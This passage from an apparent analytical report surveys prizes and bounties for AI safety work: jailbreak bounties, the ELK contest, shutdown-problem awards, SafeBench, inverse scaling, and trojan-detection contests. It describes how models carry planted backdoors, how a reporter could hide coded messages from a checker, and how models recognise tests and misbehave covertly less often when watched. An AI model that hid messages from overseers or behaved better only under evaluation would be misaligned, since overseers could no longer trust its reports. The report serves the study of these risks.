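Cash can also encourage entrants to hold back what they find. Suppose somebody found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in June 2026 and guessed that OpenAI would soon double its reward. They could expect to earn more by waiting if there was more than a 50% chance that the method would still work and nobody else would claim the money first. Rewarding only the first success makes people hurry, but once somebody has won, anyone with a different method has a reason to save it for the next contest. A sponsor can reduce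 this by paying for every distinct weakness and fixing each one quickly, so that an unused method loses its value. Academic attackers on AES had less reason to wait, because a rival could publish first.

The AES competition discarded broken designs, but an AI company usually wants to keep its model, so somebody has to repair the weakness. Anthropic left its safeguards unchanged during the public test so that everyone attacked the same system, and promised to use the results in later versions. It did not report in its announcement whether the four successful methods failed against the next version.

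The company has since made the bounty more continuous. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes an invite-only programme for Claude Opus 4 that began in May 2025. Anthropic also accepts reports of universal jailbreaks found on public forums if they concern biological threats. In another document, Anthropic lists several "rapid response options" for reported weaknesses and acknowledges their trade-offs. A filter that blocks one attack may also refuse a larger number of harmless questions, as Anthropic's early prototype did.

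A sponsor could pay part of the reward for the break and the rest once the finder or another attacker has tested the repair. DARPA could check a repair by running the program again. But if the old attack fails on a repaired AI model, that shows only that the company has blocked that attack. The tester would also have to try variations, and still could not prove that no variation would work.

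## Prizes for alignment ideas, 2017 to 2023

Between 2017 and 2023, several funders offered prizes for ideas about AI systems that nobody had built yet. Entering was cheap because most entries needed only one author and no laboratory. Judging the entries was difficult, more so than judging the weaknesses in existing systems that bounties pay for. Some sponsors cared as much about finding promising people as about the ideas.

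### Four rounds of the AI Alignment Prize

In November 2017, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2017) offered $5,000 for new, publicly posted work that improved the understanding of alignment. They announced the prize on LessWrong, an online forum for discussing alignment research, and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, provided the money. The organisers liked the first entries enough to triple the payout, and they ran three more rounds.

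| Deadline | Entries | Winners | Total paid | Paid per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | Over 40 | 6 | $15,000 | About $375 |
| April 2018 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 | $405 |
| June 2018 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 | $833 |
| December 2018 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 | $2,000 |

These payments add up to $60,000. A LessWrong page gives the total as $50,000 but lists the same four amounts, so that figure is probably an arithmetic mistake.

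The average payment per entry rose fivefold while the number of entries fell by three-quarters. One reader expected the decline to stop by itself, since fewer rivals meant a better chance of winning, but the organisers ended the prize before anyone could find out. The decline may be smaller than it looks, because the figure of 12 counts participants, who could each submit several pieces, and the last round allowed only one entry per person. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) still treated the drop as real, and extended the last round from two and a half months to five and a half.

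In *Announcement*, Mowshowitz and Slepnev said the prize had stimulated a lot of good work but was not worth continuing in its current form. Slepnev said he had suggested cancelling it, mainly because it wasn't fun to work on a project that didn't grow. He thought the prize offered too little money and prestige, and that nobody would do good safety work just for a chance at $5,000. He guessed that ten times the money would mostly attract bad entries. Running the prize also took up the organisers' time. They promised to write up their lessons, but readers were later still asking for the write-up.

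One entrant suggested another reason for the decline. About 30 people who didn't normally work on alignment may have tried early on, then given up because the winning entries looked more polished than anything they could produce.

### Paying for work that was already under way

In the April 2018 round, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter won first prize for a 67-page paper. A reader of *Announcement* objected that they had obviously been writing it already, so the prize had not caused it. The reply apparently came from Christiano, since the writer says he would keep any money the prize saved. He wanted people who did good alignment research to have plenty of money, whether or not a prize had prompted it. He added that if judges tried to reward only work the prize had caused, every winner would have to make it look as though the prize had prompted their work.

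Judges can't check what an entrant would have done without the prize, which is a good reason not to make additionality a condition of winning. But the sponsor still needs to know whether the prize leads to work that wouldn't have happened otherwise, and the only evidence on that is a few people's recollections.

Scott Garrabrant won the first round with a classification of the ways optimising for a measure can defeat the purpose behind it. In the comments on *Announcement* (2018), which Slepnev posted under the username cousin_it, Garrabrant said his entry had been sitting in his drafts folder, 20% written, for months. He said he would probably not have finished it without the prize, and that finishing it got him started on writing publicly. Vanessa Kosoy won $7,500 in the third round for an essay explaining her research programme. She said that without the prize she would probably have written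 it much later or not at all, because she was reluctant to publish anything that lacked substantial theorems.

Garrabrant and Kosoy both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies alignment, so the prize didn't bring them into the field. It led them to explain their ideas. This was useful, since Mowshowitz and Slepnev found Kosoy's essay much more accessible than earlier writing on the topic, but some readers had hoped for more. One felt that after the first round the prize mostly rewarded established people for what they would have done anyway, and stopped thinking about entering.

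Another reader believed that every winner either worked on alignment full time or had money to live on while they did. Alexander Turner, who won $2,500 in the third round and $7,500 in the fourth, replied that he had developed his first winning idea in five to ten spare hours a week while studying and doing research on molecules. But he had done so for a job or study application and a statistics project, so his case shows that the prize could reach somebody outside the profession without showing that it caused the work.

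Some readers thought a year was too short to judge, because researchers will spend six months on an idea only if they expect a reward, and that expectation takes time to build. On this view, sponsors have to pay established researchers at first to convince others that the money is real. The AI Alignment Prize could not test this argument, because the organisers announced one round at a time and never promised to continue. One reader proposed splitting the money between a prestigious award for the best work and a standing offer, with payments from the latter reduced by any salary or grant the author had already received for the work. This would direct money towards people without funding, and a sponsor can check someone's funding far more easily than their motives.

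### Getting an AI to report what it knows

Christiano later founded the Alignment Research Center, which is unrelated to the ARC Prize. In early 2022 the center ran a larger contest on a problem it calls eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK: how to train an AI to answer simple questions honestly when it knows the answer and the people asking do not.

The standard example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault by operating machinery too complicated for people to follow. People check on the diamond through a camera. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen showing a picture of it in front of the camera. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show, and it may have to keep track of the theft and the screen to do this accurately. People want to train another part, the reporter, to use that information to answer "Is the diamond still there?"

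Developers can train the reporter only on cases where they know the right answer. An honest reporter, which translates the predictor's information into words, will do well on those cases. But so will a reporter that works out what a person watching the video would believe, which the Alignment Research Center calls a human simulator. The two give different answers only when the camera fools people, and in those cases nobody can supply a correct training answer. If the human simulator is simpler than the honest reporter, training may well produce it.

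Each entrant in the contest described a training method, and the Alignment Research Center tried to describe a possible situation in which the method would still produce a human simulator. The center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* set a minimum prize of $5,000 for any proposal that survived all the counterexamples already listed. A proposal could therefore win without solving the problem, as long as it forced the center to think of a new counterexample. A new idea that was promising enough or especially hard to break could win $50,000. If the center published another counterexample during the contest, later entries had to survive that one too.

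This was a clever way to define a win condition for theoretical work, because the center could check a proposal against a list without knowing what a solution would look like. But the center was sponsor, opponent and judge, and it acknowledged that the rules weren't fully precise and that it would award prizes at its own discretion.

### A popular proposal and its counterexamples

One group of proposals relied on the fact that an honest reporter's answers depend on what happened, while a human simulator's answers depend only on the video. If two situations look identical on camera but the diamond is missing in one, the honest reporter gives two different answers and the simulator gives the same answer twice. A trainer could therefore reward reporters whose answers vary more. But a human simulator could vary its answers without being honest by using the predictor's internal state as a source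 of random numbers to pick any story that fits the video, then answering as if that story were true.

Many entrants tried to fix this by rewarding only useful variation. They proposed training a helper AI to reconstruct the predictor's internal state from the reporter's answers, and rewarding the reporter when the helper succeeded. Honest answers should be much more useful to the helper than random stories.

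The center's counterexample was a reporter that hides a code in its wording. If the reporter can phrase "yes" in two ways, each answer can carry one bit of information, and 100 answers can carry 100 bits. The reporter could use this code to pass the helper useful information while telling people only what they already believed. The center thought such codes would almost always be available, so proposals that failed in this way received only an honourable mention.

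Better proposals removed the reporter's choice of wording and checked its answers against one another. To show that these could still fail, the center had to assume that the video leaves some questions open in any complicated situation, and that a reporter could use its answers to those questions to send a coded message. Twenty independent yes-or-no questions would allow 2²⁰, or about a million, different messages, all consistent with the video. The center considered this a substantial extra assumption, so it awarded prizes to the proposals that had forced it to make that assumption. The winning proposals did not provide a safe training method, but they identified a kind of failure that such a method would have to withstand.

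### What the center got for $274,000

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals. The center awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. The center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* covers only 30 proposals from before 14 January, so about 167 came in the last month.

Nobody won $50,000. Several entries contained perspectives, tricks or counterexamples that were new to the center, but most explored approaches it had already considered, and it said it had underestimated how similar the proposals would be. It lists 16 winning people or teams under the helper AI approach alone. Paying many people to try the same idea is probably a poor way to find a solution, because duplicate attempts add little to the chance of success.

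But the center had other reasons to pay. Its rules allowed prizes for ideas it had already considered, because it wanted to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing. It answered basic questions and gave quick opinions on rough outlines. It also hoped to find people to hire, at a time when its research staff consisted of Christiano and Mark Xu. Duplication is less of a waste when hiring, because someone who reaches an idea within a few weeks that specialists have already taken seriously has shown that they can do this kind of work.

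The results are less useful for judging the people who didn't win, and an outside employer would be wrong to treat not winning as a bad sign. The center said that it had made many fuzzy judgement calls, that its standards had differed slightly between the two halves of the contest, and that some interesting ideas had received nothing because they failed against a listed counterexample.

### The AI Alignment Awards

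*Announcing AI Alignment Awards* describes two contests open to people with no experience in safety research. One was on goal misgeneralisation, where an AI learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs elsewhere. The other was on the shutdown problem, or how to design a capable AI that neither resists being switched off nor tries to cause it.

The organisers of the AI Alignment Awards research contest advertised prizes of up to $100,000 but warned that most would be between $1,000 and $20,000. *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* reports 118 submissions, seven main prizes totalling $61,000, and five honourable mentions of $1,000 each. The largest prize, $16,000, went to Elliott Thornley, who proved theorems about why useful agents tend to care whether somebody presses their shutdown button, then proposed training an agent to have no preference between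 earlier and later shutdown.

Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 for a short impossibility proof. It concerns two conditions that seem reasonable for an agent that should do its job well without caring whether people shut it down:

- If two actions carry the same chance of shutdown, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected utility, which is the average value of its results by the agent's own measure.
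- If one action leads to higher utility both when shutdown happens and when it doesn't, the agent prefers that action, whatever it does to the chance of shutdown.

Snyder showed that an agent that satisfies both conditions can end up in a cycle. The numbers below are an invented example of this.

| Action | Chance of shutdown | Utility if shut down | Utility if not | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
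| A | 90% | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| B | 90% | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| C | 10% | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| D | 10% | 11 | 1 | 2 |

The agent prefers A to B and C to D, because the chance of shutdown is the same within each pair and A and C have higher expected utility. It also prefers B to C and D to A, because B does better than C, and D better than A, whether or not shutdown happens. These preferences form a cycle, so whatever the agent chooses, it would prefer another option. Any solution to the shutdown problem must give up at least one of the two conditions.

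Anyone can check a proof like this in a few minutes, but the judges still had to decide what it was worth. Other winning entries had less definite results. The judge John Wentworth wrote that Thane Ruthenis's proposal "isn't particularly promising", as Ruthenis recognised, but that it showed an unusually strong grasp of one part of the problem. Ruthenis also received $11,000. The judges apparently valued understanding for its own sake, which makes sense in a contest meant partly to find new researchers.

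Some machine-learning researchers had objected to the panel when the contest opened. The expert judges came from a small circle and had published little at the field's main conferences, so established researchers might distrust large sums awarded on subjective criteria. Even a fair panel can't give a winner the standing that the farm-machinery medals carried if most of the field has never heard of it.

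### When the sponsor goes bankrupt

The Future Fund was a charitable fund tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. On 23 September 2022, Beckstead and colleagues, who ran the fund, offered prizes of between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that informed their fundamental assumptions about the future of AI (*Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, 2022). The contest was due to close on 23 December, but before then FTX filed for bankruptcy and the fund's staff resigned. Beckstead added a personal note to the announcement saying that the prizes were now very unlikely to be paid.

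Arel (2022) wrote on 13 November, in *Will AI Worldview Prize Funding Be Replaced?*, that he had spent a couple of weeks on research for the contest and had planned to spend another five. He asked whether another funder would replace the prize money.

Entrants bore the risk that the sponsor would run out of money between the announcement and the award. Arel lost two weeks, but someone in a contest lasting several years could lose far more. Placing the prize money with a third party guards against a sponsor changing its mind, and it would have helped here too, although the sum was large to set aside for a three-month contest. This precaution matters even more if prizes need years to change what people work on.

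Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, announced a similar contest, and Beckstead advised entrants to save their work for it. The contest sought new considerations about when AI would transform society and how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe. According to Open Philanthropy, the judges' estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe, if AGI arrived by 2070, ranged from about 5% to about 50%. Open Philanthropy kept the judges' names secret so that entrants could not write to please a particular judge.

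Schukraft (2023) reports in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the contest drew 135 submissions and awarded six prizes worth $225,000 in total. Several winners argued that the danger from AI was smaller than many in the field believed. David Wheaton, for example, estimated a less than 1% chance that an AI would become deceptively aligned by default. The foundation deserves credit for paying for arguments against its own concerns. Schukraft cautioned that the judges didn't endorse every conclusion and that a different panel could reasonably have picked different winners.

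The foundation also gave the Forecasting Research Institute a $75,000 recognition prize for a 2022 tournament on existential risks, which it called the best recent challenge to its views on AI. The tournament had finished months before the contest opened and was not an entry. The foundation had not funded it, though it later recommended $6.3 million in grants for the institute's research.

### The people the contests found

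Some people won prizes in more than one contest. John Maxwell, who had no affiliation when he won $2,000 in the first round of the AI Alignment Prize, won again in the ELK contest. Ruthenis won an ELK prize before his success in the AI Alignment Awards. These repeat wins suggest that different judges saw ability in the same people, and that some winners kept working on alignment problems.

Some of the winning ideas also led to further work. David Manheim and Garrabrant turned Garrabrant's classification into a formal paper within a few months. *Prize and fast track to alignment research at ALTER* describes another contest, which offered $50,000 for the best contribution to Kosoy's research programme submitted before October 2023. The contest was also explicitly a recruitment test, since ALTER, the organisation behind it, might offer the winners a job.

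But many winners were already known in the field. The ELK winners included Carl Shulman, who had co-written the 2013 model of racing AI teams, and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy. Prizes also affected people who never won one. A LessWrong user called SilentCal wrote in 2018 that the first round had spurred him to put some effort into alignment, for reasons that had little to do with money. He guessed that it had made him feel serious researchers wanted ideas from amateurs. To measure this effect, a sponsor would have to follow up with everyone who entered or considered entering, and compare them with similar people who had never heard of the contest. None of these sponsors reported doing so.

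Harms's fund for corrigibility research now offers both prizes and grants. In *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026), he planned to spend at least $200,000 in 2026, about half of it on prizes for work done that year. People don't have to apply for a prize, and the same work can win more than once, including in later years. That partly answers the complaint that short contests can't support long projects, although Harms admits that the fund may not last. According to *Corrigibility Research Fund grantees round 1*, over 100 applicants asked for about $2.5 million in grants, and eight received a total of $132,000. Harms hopes that grants will get projects started and prizes will reward the results, so that researchers without savings don't have to work unpaid in the meantime.

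## Prizes for safety benchmarks and for scores on them

Some funders have paid people to build new safety benchmarks. A panel still has to judge these entries, just as judges had to assess the arguments in the contests for alignment ideas. Other funders have paid for high scores on a test. This seems to avoid the need for such judgments, because running the test produces a score, but it works only if the test is sound enough to decide who gets the money.

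### Paying people to build a benchmark

In 2022 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, offered prizes of $50,000 to $100,000 for benchmark ideas that could help reduce existential risks from AI. It promised to award at least $100,000 in total, and up to $500,000 if the entries were good enough. Entrants could submit a short description of how the benchmark would work instead of building it. The contest was due to stay open until August 2023, but its money came from the Future Fund, which collapsed with FTX. A forum user who had no part in the decision later wrote that the contest had been cancelled and that its funding had probably been cut.

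The center's next contest, SafeBench, paid for finished benchmarks. The Center for AI Safety's *$250K in Prizes* gives the terms. The contest ran from March 2024 to February 2025 with $250,000 from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder. Entrants had to supply their code and publish it along with their data, unless the benchmark dealt with a dangerous ability. Judges considered how clearly a benchmark assessed safety, whether progress on it would be beneficial, and how easily others could measure that progress. The center's newsletter *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring* reports that they chose eight winners from nearly 100 entries.

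| Winner | Prize | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | $50,000 | Solving 40 professional-level hacking exercises |
| AgentDojo | $50,000 | Resisting instructions that an attacker hides in the data an AI agent reads |
| BackdoorLLM | $50,000 | Resisting various ways of planting hidden behaviour in a language model |
| CVE-Bench | $20,000 | Exploiting 40 critical flaws in web applications |
| JailBreakV | $20,000 | Resisting jailbreaks, in models that read both text and images |
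| Poser | $20,000 | Detecting deceptive models from their internal workings |
| SAD | $20,000 | A model's knowledge of itself and its situation |
| BioLP-bench | $20,000 | Finding errors in instructions for biology experiments |

Four of the eight benchmarks (Cybench, CVE-Bench, SAD and BioLP-bench) measure abilities that could make a model more dangerous. Developers need such tests to know when a model requires stronger safeguards, so it was reasonable to reward people for building them. But a prize for the highest score on Cybench would reward people for making models better at hacking.

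By April 2025 the American and British AI safety institutes and Anthropic had all used Cybench to evaluate leading models. The center's newsletter names no such users for the other seven winners. But in February 2026 Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported that the model could solve nearly all the exercises, so the benchmark could no longer measure differences in hacking ability between leading models.

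SafeBench probably caused less of this work than the list of winners suggests. Entrants could submit an existing paper if it was published after the contest opened. Invariant Labs and its partners at ETH Zurich had released AgentDojo in 2024 and presented it at a leading conference before it won, according to the company's *AgentDojo wins competition*. Two established research groups at Stanford built Cybench, according to Stanford Law School's *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize*. Such teams have good reasons to publish benchmarks without a prize, because other researchers cite them. For these teams, SafeBench may have worked much like a recognition prize, although its announcement could have influenced which benchmarks they chose to build.

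### Paying for tasks that larger models do worse

In the Inverse Scaling Prize, researchers at New York University and FAR AI, a safety non-profit, sought tasks on which larger language models did worse. Models usually improve at a task as they get larger and train on more data, so the exceptions might reveal faults that would worsen with further growth. In one winning task, models had to redefine π as 462 and give its first digit. Larger models were more likely to wrongly answer 3.

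The contest ran from June to October 2022. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports 99 entries over two rounds. In their announcement, the organisers counted just over 80 unique entries. The totals probably differ because people could revise a first-round entry and submit it again.

| Tier | Prizes offered | Value of each | Prizes awarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand prize | 1 | $100,000 | 0 |
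| Second prize | 5 | $20,000 | 0 |
| Third prize | 10 | $5,000 | 11 |

At these values the winners received $55,000 of a possible $250,000. The organisers awarded no higher prizes because they thought no task had shown convincingly enough that failing it would have serious real-world consequences.

The organisers checked entries more carefully than most sponsors of small prizes do. Entrants had to show the trend on publicly available GPT-3 models. The organisers then repeated the test on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so nobody could win by finding a quirk of GPT-3. They also paid contractors to answer a sample of at least 50 questions from each winning task. Without that check, someone could have swapped the answers to a list of true-or-false questions to produce a task on which better models scored worse.

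One winning task still had a flaw. It tests a simple form of logical argument in 1,236 questions, and a reader of *Inverse Scaling Prize second round winners* noticed that the correct answer always seemed to be "yes". A model that always answered "yes" would score 100% and one that always answered "no" would score zero, regardless of their ability to reason logically. McKenzie and colleagues later acknowledged this limitation.

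Many of the trends then reversed in larger models. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested the 11 winning tasks on Google's PaLM, whose largest version was trained with about five times as much computing as any model in the contest. Performance still fell with size on only four tasks. On six it fell and then recovered, and on one it rose throughout.

Wei and colleagues suggest that many of these tasks contain an easier, misleading task. A small model can do neither task, so it guesses. A medium-sized model does the easier task and gets the real question wrong, while a large model can ignore the easier task. They didn't test this explanation, and they caution that the largest model often did no better than the smallest.

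The Prompt Injection task, in which a model has to repeat or capitalise some text without obeying a command inside it, showed the opposite trend. Models improved up to a certain size, then got worse as they became better at following instructions. AgentDojo and Gray Swan's public contest now both test whether hidden commands can hijack agents, so the $5,000 for this third prize looks well spent.

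The tasks did show what the contest required on the models of 2022, so the reversals don't mean that the winners cheated or that the organisers judged badly. But a sponsor who wants a lasting finding should hold back part of the prize money until someone has tested the finding on the next generation of models.

### Hiding an answer and paying people to find it

Judging is simplest when the organisers already know the answer. In a trojan (or backdoor) attack, someone trains a hidden behaviour into a model. The model behaves normally unless its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase or image. Contest organisers can plant a trojan themselves and then check whether entrants find it.

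*The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest of this kind held in 2022. The organisers trained thousands of small image-recognition networks. For the main task, they put trojans in half of a set of 3,000 and told entrants which networks in a third of the set had them, so that entrants could build a detector. They scored each detector by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen trojaned network as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would score 50%.

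The winning team scored 99.98%, compared with 74% for the best of three existing detectors. In a final round, entrants faced trojans that another team had designed to escape detection, and two teams scored 100%. Entrants did much worse at finding the shape and position of the trigger in an image. The best team's guesses had an overlap score of 28%, compared with less than 7% for the existing methods.

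Even this contest had a scoring error. In a separate track, entrants tried to hide trojans from three standard detectors, and they did better the lower the detectors scored. A perfectly hidden trojan would hold a detector at 50%. A detector that scores 30% is still informative, because reversing its verdicts gives 70%. For two of the detectors, the rules therefore rewarded entrants for making their trojans detectable this way. After allowing for this, Mazeika and colleagues found that the winning methods still beat the standard ones.

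The 2023 contest moved to language models. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that each model contained 1,000 triggers, ten for each of 100 target sentences. Entrants saw all the target sentences and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to work out the triggers for the other 80. Half the score depended on how closely their guesses matched the planted triggers, and half on whether the guesses made the model produce the target sentence.

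The best teams scored only about 0.16 out of 1 for matching the triggers, roughly what they could have got by picking random sentences that resembled the known triggers. They were far better at making the model produce the target sentences, because it also produced them in response to many inputs that nobody had planted. A team that got the model to produce every target sentence and scored 0.16 for matching would get an overall score of 0.58 without having recovered the attacker's triggers.

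Known answers made the contest's trojan track quick to judge. Within days of the close, the organisers had contacted that track's likely winners, but they were still evaluating entries to the red-teaming track by hand (Mazeika, 2023, *TDC 2023 Update*).

### Jane Street's three models

In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered $50,000 for finding hidden triggers in three large language models. Entrants could download the models and query them online. The organisers had apparently used 20,000 hours of chip time to plant the triggers, according to zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*.

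Jane Street reported that three people found the full trigger and behaviour for the first model and that nobody fully identified those of the other two, according to the blogger tushard in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*. The first model's trigger was a starting position for the Game of Life, a simulation in which cells on a grid live or die by fixed rules. Given one, the model worked out the next position.

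The organisers would have had trouble deciding who had won if they had not known the answer. Kruger (2026) claimed in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* to have solved all three models. tushard found that the first model wrote a less secure password check after a note giving the year as 2025, but not after one giving it as 2026. The effect held up in repeated tests, but it was not the planted trigger. Jane Street also reported other false leads, such as unexpected German text from the third model.

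Entrants have to trust that the sponsor won't change the answer afterwards. Vulcora's *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* describes a simple protection. Before its contest started, the company published a cryptographic commitment, a kind of digital fingerprint of the answer. Nobody can work out the answer from the fingerprint, but once the company reveals the answer, anyone can check that the two match. A similar safeguard against the Board of Longitude's later conditions would have helped Harrison.

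### What a planted answer leaves untested

tushard's false lead arguably matters more than the real trigger. A programmer would rather know that a model sometimes writes insecure password checks than that it can play the Game of Life. But the contest paid only for what its organisers had hidden. A team that found a serious fault nobody had planted would have earned nothing for it.

Entrants in these contests also knew that there was something to find, and in 2023 they knew what the model would say. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) argues that a practical detector can't assume anything about the trigger or the hidden behaviour. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* adds that ordinary models contain countless behaviours that resemble backdoors. For example, a model that answers in Spanish after the words "Respond Spanish" is reacting to a harmless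 trigger. An open-ended search will therefore produce many false alarms.

The share of models that have trojans matters just as much. Suppose a detector catches 99% of trojaned models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. In a contest where half the models have trojans, 99% of its alarms are correct. If only one model in 1,000 on a public website has a trojan, about 9% of its alarms are correct, because clean models far outnumber trojaned ones. A sponsor could partly correct for this by including far more clean models and penalizing entrants for each false alarm.

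The most serious gap concerns faults that nobody planted. An organiser who trains a trojan into a model may leave traces that a detector learns to recognise. The 2022 winners detected trojans from simple statistics about each network's parameters. Mazeika and colleagues see this as encouraging evidence that trojans are hard to insert without leaving traces. But a model that became deceptive during ordinary training might not have such traces. A trojan contest could set aside part of its prize money for finding serious unplanted faults, like the real flaws that finalists found in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge.

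### When the answer key is wrong

Most benchmarks contain hundreds of questions with answers that people wrote, and people make mistakes. In SWE-bench Verified, AI systems try to repair real software bugs, and each repair is tested. OpenAI released this version of SWE-bench in 2024, after paying software developers to screen out faulty problems. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that rejected correct repairs.

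That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If the tests rejected every honest repair for those 82, a perfect programmer would score no more than 84%. If a sponsor had offered $1 million for a score of 90%, no honest entrant could have won it.

However, an entrant might have won by memorising the answers. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. A model that has memorised the original repair can reproduce it and pass a test that rejects every other correct solution. Together, the two faults would favour an entrant that had memorised the answers over one that could do the work, so a higher threshold would make the prize less likely to go to the more capable entrant.

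Even mathematics benchmarks, whose problems have exact answers, can contain many errors. In June 2026 Epoch AI, the research group behind the FrontierMath benchmark, published a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Specialists had written those problems for a test meant to be reliable at the limit of what AI systems could do. Safety benchmarks are likely to have more disputed answers, because reasonable people disagree about what counts as a harmful or deceptive reply.

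Errors in a benchmark do less damage when researchers use it to track progress than when a sponsor awards prizes for scores on it. Researchers can correct the benchmark and recalculate the old scores, but a sponsor who has already paid the wrong team can't easily get the money back.

### When a model recognises the test

A correct safety benchmark can still mislead if a model behaves better when it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models could tell test material from records of real use. On the same measure used for the trojan detectors, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83%, compared with 92% for people.

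Models can behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from its user. The rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often reasoned that they were probably being tested, and when the researchers varied this belief, models acted covertly less often when they thought they were being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a panel of experts under Yoshua Bengio, concludes that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

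A prize could worsen the problem of models behaving better when they recognise a test. Suppose one model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks and 10% of the tests it doesn't recognise, but in only 1% of the tests it does. If it recognises 90% of tests, its measured rate is 1.9%. It would win a prize for the lowest measured rate against a model that misbehaves in 3% of both tests and real tasks, although it is more than three times as likely to misbehave in real use. This can happen without the developer intending it, because a team that trains many versions and enters the one with the best score will tend to pick a version that recognises tests well. Keeping the questions secret doesn't prevent this, because a model can recognise a question as artificial without having seen it before.

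### Making a score safer to pay for

The strictest way to keep test problems hidden is to collect them after entries close. *K Prize round one closed; what's next* (Konwinski, 2025) describes a contest for AI systems that repair software bugs, with $1 million for the first open-source system to solve 90% of the problems. TechCrunch reported in July 2025 that the first-round winner had solved 7.5%. The organisers started collecting the test problems only after 616 teams had submitted their systems, so no entrant could have trained on them. ARC Prize, by contrast, reused its first private puzzles for years.

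New questions also have not been checked for errors, so a sponsor who writes them late needs to audit them before paying. OpenAI looked only at problems that models often failed, which is a good way to find tests that are too strict. A sponsor would also have to check a sample of the problems the winner passed, in case some tests were too lenient. At five hours a problem, checking 138 problems would take one expert about four months. That much work is reasonable for a $1 million prize, but hardly for a $20,000 one. Losing teams could do some of the checking if the sponsor published the questions and paid for every error they found.

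Benchmarks also need an expiry date. Cybench became too easy within about 18 months, and most of the inverse scaling trends changed once a larger model was available. Delaney warns in *AI safety prizes* that interpretability research may change direction so quickly that a prize for one approach is much less relevant a year later. But if a sponsor withdraws a prize every year, nobody will begin a three-year project to win it. The sponsor could promise the money for several years, keep each test for only one, and announce in advance who will choose the next test.

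Another team should repeat the result before the sponsor pays in full. Replication needs the same care as the original test. An early version of Wei and colleagues' paper used altered prompts, and they had to rerun the tasks with the exact originals before anyone could fairly compare the results. The second team should test a safety method on models that its inventor has never used, as the Inverse Scaling Prize did with its private models.

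Replication won't expose a model that recognises every test, because the second team's test may look just as artificial as the first. The sponsor could compare the model's score with its behaviour in records of real use, if its developer and users agree to share them. Researchers have also trained a model on a single correct answer and brought out abilities it was hiding. But the same training sometimes improved honest models, so a higher score afterwards doesn't prove that a model was hiding anything. Until such checks become more reliable, a sponsor takes less risk by paying for a better detector or a well-made benchmark than by paying for a model that appears to behave well.

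## Proposals for larger AI safety prizes, set against the evidence

None of the alignment contests held up to 2023 paid out as much as $300,000, but several people have proposed prizes of many millions of dollars, and a few have mentioned a billion or more. A larger sum could pay for work that a $5,000 prize can't, such as a year of computing time or the development of a device. It would also make a badly written win condition much more expensive.

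### A billion-dollar alignment prize

In autumn 2022, a junior researcher at Rethink Priorities spent about 16 hours studying the idea of a heavily advertised contest for hard alignment problems, with a prize of up to $1 billion. Holden Karnofsky had suggested that sum as a placeholder. The researcher had no experience with prizes and warned that the study probably contained mistakes. The study also predates the collapse of FTX, which had been a likely source of the money. The researcher showed every step of the estimate, so it is easy to see where it might go wrong.

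The estimate starts from the seven Millennium Prizes, which the Clay Mathematics Institute announced in 2000. Superlinear, a prize website, had estimated that people spent 1 million hours on one of the seven problems, P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. Multiplying by seven gives 7 million hours over about 20 years, or 350,000 a year. The final step is a guess that a well-run alignment prize would attract half a year's worth of that attention, or 175,000 hours.

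$1,000,000,000 ÷ 175,000 hours ≈ $5,700 an hour

The author doubted that a $100 million prize would attract many fewer entries and thought there was a 5% chance of a result ten times better.

| Outcome | Hours of research | Cost per hour, $1bn prize | Cost per hour, $100m prize | Cost per hour, $100m prize with 20% fewer hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle estimate | 175,000 | $5,700 | $570 | $710 |
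| 5% chance | 1,750,000 | $570 | $57 | $71 |

The same author estimates that people had spent about 3.1 million hours on AI safety by then, so the middle outcome would add only about 5%. Salaries look much cheaper. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) paid experienced safety researchers $150 an hour. At that rate, $1 billion would buy 6.7 million hours, 38 times as many as the prize would.

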